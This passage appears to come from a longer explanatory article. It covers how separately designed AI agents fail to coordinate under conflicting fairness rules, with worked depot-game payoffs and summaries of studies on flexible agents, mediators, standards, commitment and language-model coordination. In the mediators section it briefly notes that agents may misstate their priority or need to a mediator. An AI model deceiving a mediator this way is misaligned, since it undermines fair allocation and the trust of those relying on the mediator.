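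A stronger cue can also help. In *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points* (Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng, 2022), pairs of players tried to choose the same slice of a pie with one red slice. When the only other slice was white, the results resembled those of Crawford and colleagues. When there were ten white slices, the share of people choosing the red one was about 20% higher, even in games where the players had different favourites. Players were still less likely to choose it in those games than when their payoffs were equal.

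### Two ideas of a fair outcome

Designers may disagree even when none of them is selfish. Suppose two delivery companies, Ash and Birch, each build an agent that chooses where to exchange parcels. The agents earn nothing if they go to different depots. Otherwise the payoffs, with Ash's first, are:

| | Birch goes to North | Birch goes to South |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash goes to North** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
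| **Ash goes to South** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Ash's designer thinks the fairest outcome has the highest total payoff, and trains an agent that goes to North, where the total is 6 instead of 4. Birch's designer thinks the fairest outcome is the best one for whoever gets least, and trains an agent that goes to South, where the lower payoff is 2 instead of 1. Because the agents go to different depots, they earn nothing. Either company would have done better by adopting the other's idea of fairness, but if both had switched, the agents would have swapped depots and still earned nothing.

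There are more than two reasonable rules. If the agents can follow a shared random signal, some well-known ones give four different answers:

| Rule | Share of exchanges at North | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Highest total** | All | 5, 1 |
| **Highest payoff for the worse-off company** | None | 2, 2 |
| **Highest product of the payoffs (Nash)** | 2/3 | 4, 1.33 |
| **Each gets the same fraction of its best payoff (Kalai and Smorodinsky)** | 6/11 | 3.64, 1.45 |

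*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when designers train agents separately by conflicting rules of this kind. All the rules it considers are impartial, meaning that it doesn't matter which player is which. When the two players' situations mirror each other, as they do for two friends with opposite tastes in restaurants, impartial rules all select a shared coin toss. Impartiality also excludes some outcomes. For instance, no impartial rule ranks payoffs of 1 and 11 above payoffs of 15 and 10, because the second pair is better for both the worse-off and the better-off player. But impartiality doesn't settle the choice between North and South.

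Stastny and colleagues trained agents on games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and on games where reasonable rules conflict. The second group included a repeated version of the depot game with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2. They used two learning methods. In one, the designer chose a fairness rule, and the agent learned to follow it and to punish partners who didn't. The other had no explicit rule but accounted for how the partner was learning.

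Separately trained agents usually cooperated in games with one obvious way to do so. In the other games, their scores fell slightly when they had trained with the same rule and steeply when they had trained with different rules. The method without an explicit rule had the same problem, because different training runs of the depot game settled on different outcomes.

Punishment could make disagreement worse. In a game on a grid, two agents could collect a coin together, which gave the highest total reward but benefited one of them more. The other could partly make up the difference by sometimes taking a coin alone. The maximum score was 1, for the best outcome under either of the two rules tested. Two agents that maximised the total reward scored 0.82, and two that also tried to limit inequality scored 0.95. A pair with one agent of each kind scored 0.12, but apparently scored 0.92 when the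 rules were swapped. A likely explanation for the low score is that the disadvantaged agent took coins that were its fair share under its own rule, and its partner punished this as cheating.

### Agents that accept several norms

Stastny and colleagues address this by giving an agent a set of acceptable fairness rules instead of one. The agent starts with any rule in its set. If its partner seems to be following a different rule, the agent picks again at random from the set, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the rules in its set. In the repeated depot game, the agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no rule in common. On the grid, making one agent in the failing pair flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

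The weakness is that a stubborn partner can exploit a flexible agent. Suppose Ash and Birch each choose between an agent that insists on its own company's favourite depot and one that accepts either. Two flexible agents that pick at random until they match will settle on each depot half the time. Ignoring the first few misses, the average payoffs are:

| | Birch is flexible | Birch insists on South |
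|---|---|---|
| **Ash is flexible** | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Ash insists on North** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Flexible agents have solved their own coordination problem, but their designers now face a similar one. The designers are playing a hawk-dove game, in which each should insist on their preferred convention only if the other is flexible.

Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is hard to avoid. When two agents follow policies from different equilibria, neither can earn more than it would in whichever equilibrium is worse for it. In the depot example, Ash can earn at most 2 and Birch at most 1. If Ash's policy for North earned more than 2 against Birch's policy for South, Ash would gain by switching to it when both were supposed to go to South, so South would not be an equilibrium. A policy that does better than this against other people's rules is therefore open to exploitation.

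### Mediators and standards

The companies could let a mediator choose for both agents. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator alongside agents that could decide whether to let it act for them. In one game, two agents each received a reward of 1 if both were selfish and 2 if both cooperated. The second agent could also sacrifice itself, which gave the first agent 5 and the second 0. A mediator trained to maximise the total reward learned to sacrifice the second agent, which then refused to let the mediator act for it.

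Ivanov and colleagues then trained the mediator to leave each agent at least as well off as it would be on its own. The mediator learned to choose cooperation about 60% of the time and sacrifice about 40%, and both agents used it at least 98% of the time. The first agent earned about 3.2 on average and the second about 1.2, compared with 1 each without a mediator. Nearly all the benefit went to the first agent because the mediator only had to offer the second slightly more than it could get alone.

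How well consent protects an agent therefore depends on what the agent expects to earn without the mediator. If Birch expects to earn nothing, it should agree to meet at North every time. If it expects 1.5 from a pair of flexible agents, it should accept North at most half the time. The companies also have to agree on what the mediator should maximise, which could restart their original argument. And if the mediator relies on what agents report, they can lie to it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent competing for a shared resource can misstate its priority or need.

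When there are more than two agents, some may prefer not to join a mediator and to benefit from the others' cooperation instead. In a game where three agents could contribute to a common fund, a mediator that only maximised its members' total attracted two agents, while the third stayed out and benefited from their contributions. Ivanov and colleagues' constrained mediator learned to contribute only about three-quarters of the time when one agent stayed out. This removed the advantage of staying out, and agents then chose to join about 92% of the time.

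A public standard requires less control over the agents, since it only has to establish which convention to expect. If an industry body recommends South, Ash should comply when it is more than 5/7 (about 71%) sure that Birch will. If the body recommends North, Birch should comply when it is more than two-thirds sure that Ash will. The experiments with skyscrapers and pies suggest that an inconspicuous recommendation might not create this much confidence.

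Whoever writes the standard decides which company gains, so both companies have reason to lobby. They may find it easier to agree before they know who will benefit. If each company expects to be in Ash's position half the time and Birch's the other half, meeting at North is worth 3 to each on average and meeting at South is worth 2. Both should then want to meet at North, which has the higher total. A company that expects to always be in Birch's position does not have this reason to choose North.

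### Committing first

One company can also try to settle the question alone by committing first. If Birch proves that its agent will always go to South, Ash earns 2 by going there too and nothing by going to North. If Ash commits to North first, it earns 5 and Birch can earn at most 1. Someone who designed both agents could use the agents' exploration rules to favour one of them, but a company needs to control only its own agent to commit first.

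People can gain this advantage without a binding commitment. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which each of two equilibria gave one player 600 points and the other 200. When both players chose at the same time, they reached the first player's preferred equilibrium in 19% of cases. This rose to 62% when she chose first, even though her partner couldn't see her choice, and to 96% when she could send a message about what she planned to do. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* reports that when players need to settle who gives way, messages generally work better if only one player can send them.

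Moving first encourages rivals to do the same. If both companies commit before they learn what the other has done, their agents will keep going to different depots. In one equilibrium of the designers' hawk-dove game, Ash insists with probability 1/3 and Birch with probability 3/7, so there is a 1/7 chance that both insist. The average payoffs are about 2.86 for Ash and 1.33 for Birch. Both companies would do better if they could agree to stay flexible.

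Software may make such races more likely. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that AI agents allow kinds of commitment that people can't make, but notes that owners might try to reprogram their agents' preferences. A company that can change its agent quickly may struggle to convince a rival that the agent will never give way.

Commitments are less dangerous if they include a way out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies changes to agents' programs that never leave any player worse off, whatever the original programs were, and sometimes leave someone better off. For example, Ash and Birch could keep their stubborn agents but add a clause to each. If the agents are about to miss each other and both have the clause, they toss a shared coin to choose a depot and both go there. The agents would then average 3.5 and 1.5 instead of nothing.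 The companies would still have to agree on the clause, but even an unequal fallback would be better for both than missing each other.

### Language models from different companies

Recent language models also have trouble coordinating when they prefer different conventions. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) finds that, without communication, models chose the same option in only 47% of cases where both wanted to match but preferred different options. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that models compete in similar ways but cooperate differently depending on their provider and generation.

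Using the same model on both sides doesn't necessarily help. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies of a model did well when they had the same favourite, because they reasoned their way to the same action. Copies of some models did badly when their favourites differed. If both insist or both give way, they fail to coordinate, and nothing in the game determines which one should insist and which should give way.

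Letting agents communicate has had mixed results. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), four agents from different model families never coordinated in a stag hunt without communication, but succeeded slightly more than half the time when they could exchange one-word messages. However, these agents all wanted the same outcome. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) finds that GPT-4o coordinated less well with communication than without it in a game where the players preferred different outcomes, though the researchers ran this game relatively few times.

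Larger markets may also create timing problems. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a dozen companies' agents ask to license the same work at once. The creator's agent interprets this as high demand and raises the price, and all the buyers withdraw, even though every agent was seeking a deal and followed its instructions.

Agents could instead sign contracts. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that others may have little reason to trust an agent's promises, because its owner can create and delete agents at will and they may never build a reputation. The paper develops ways for language models to negotiate and carry out contracts. If the depot payoffs are in money, a contract could send both agents to North and have Ash pay Birch part of its earnings. Any payment between 1 and 3 would leave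 both companies better off than meeting at South, although they would still have to agree on the amount.
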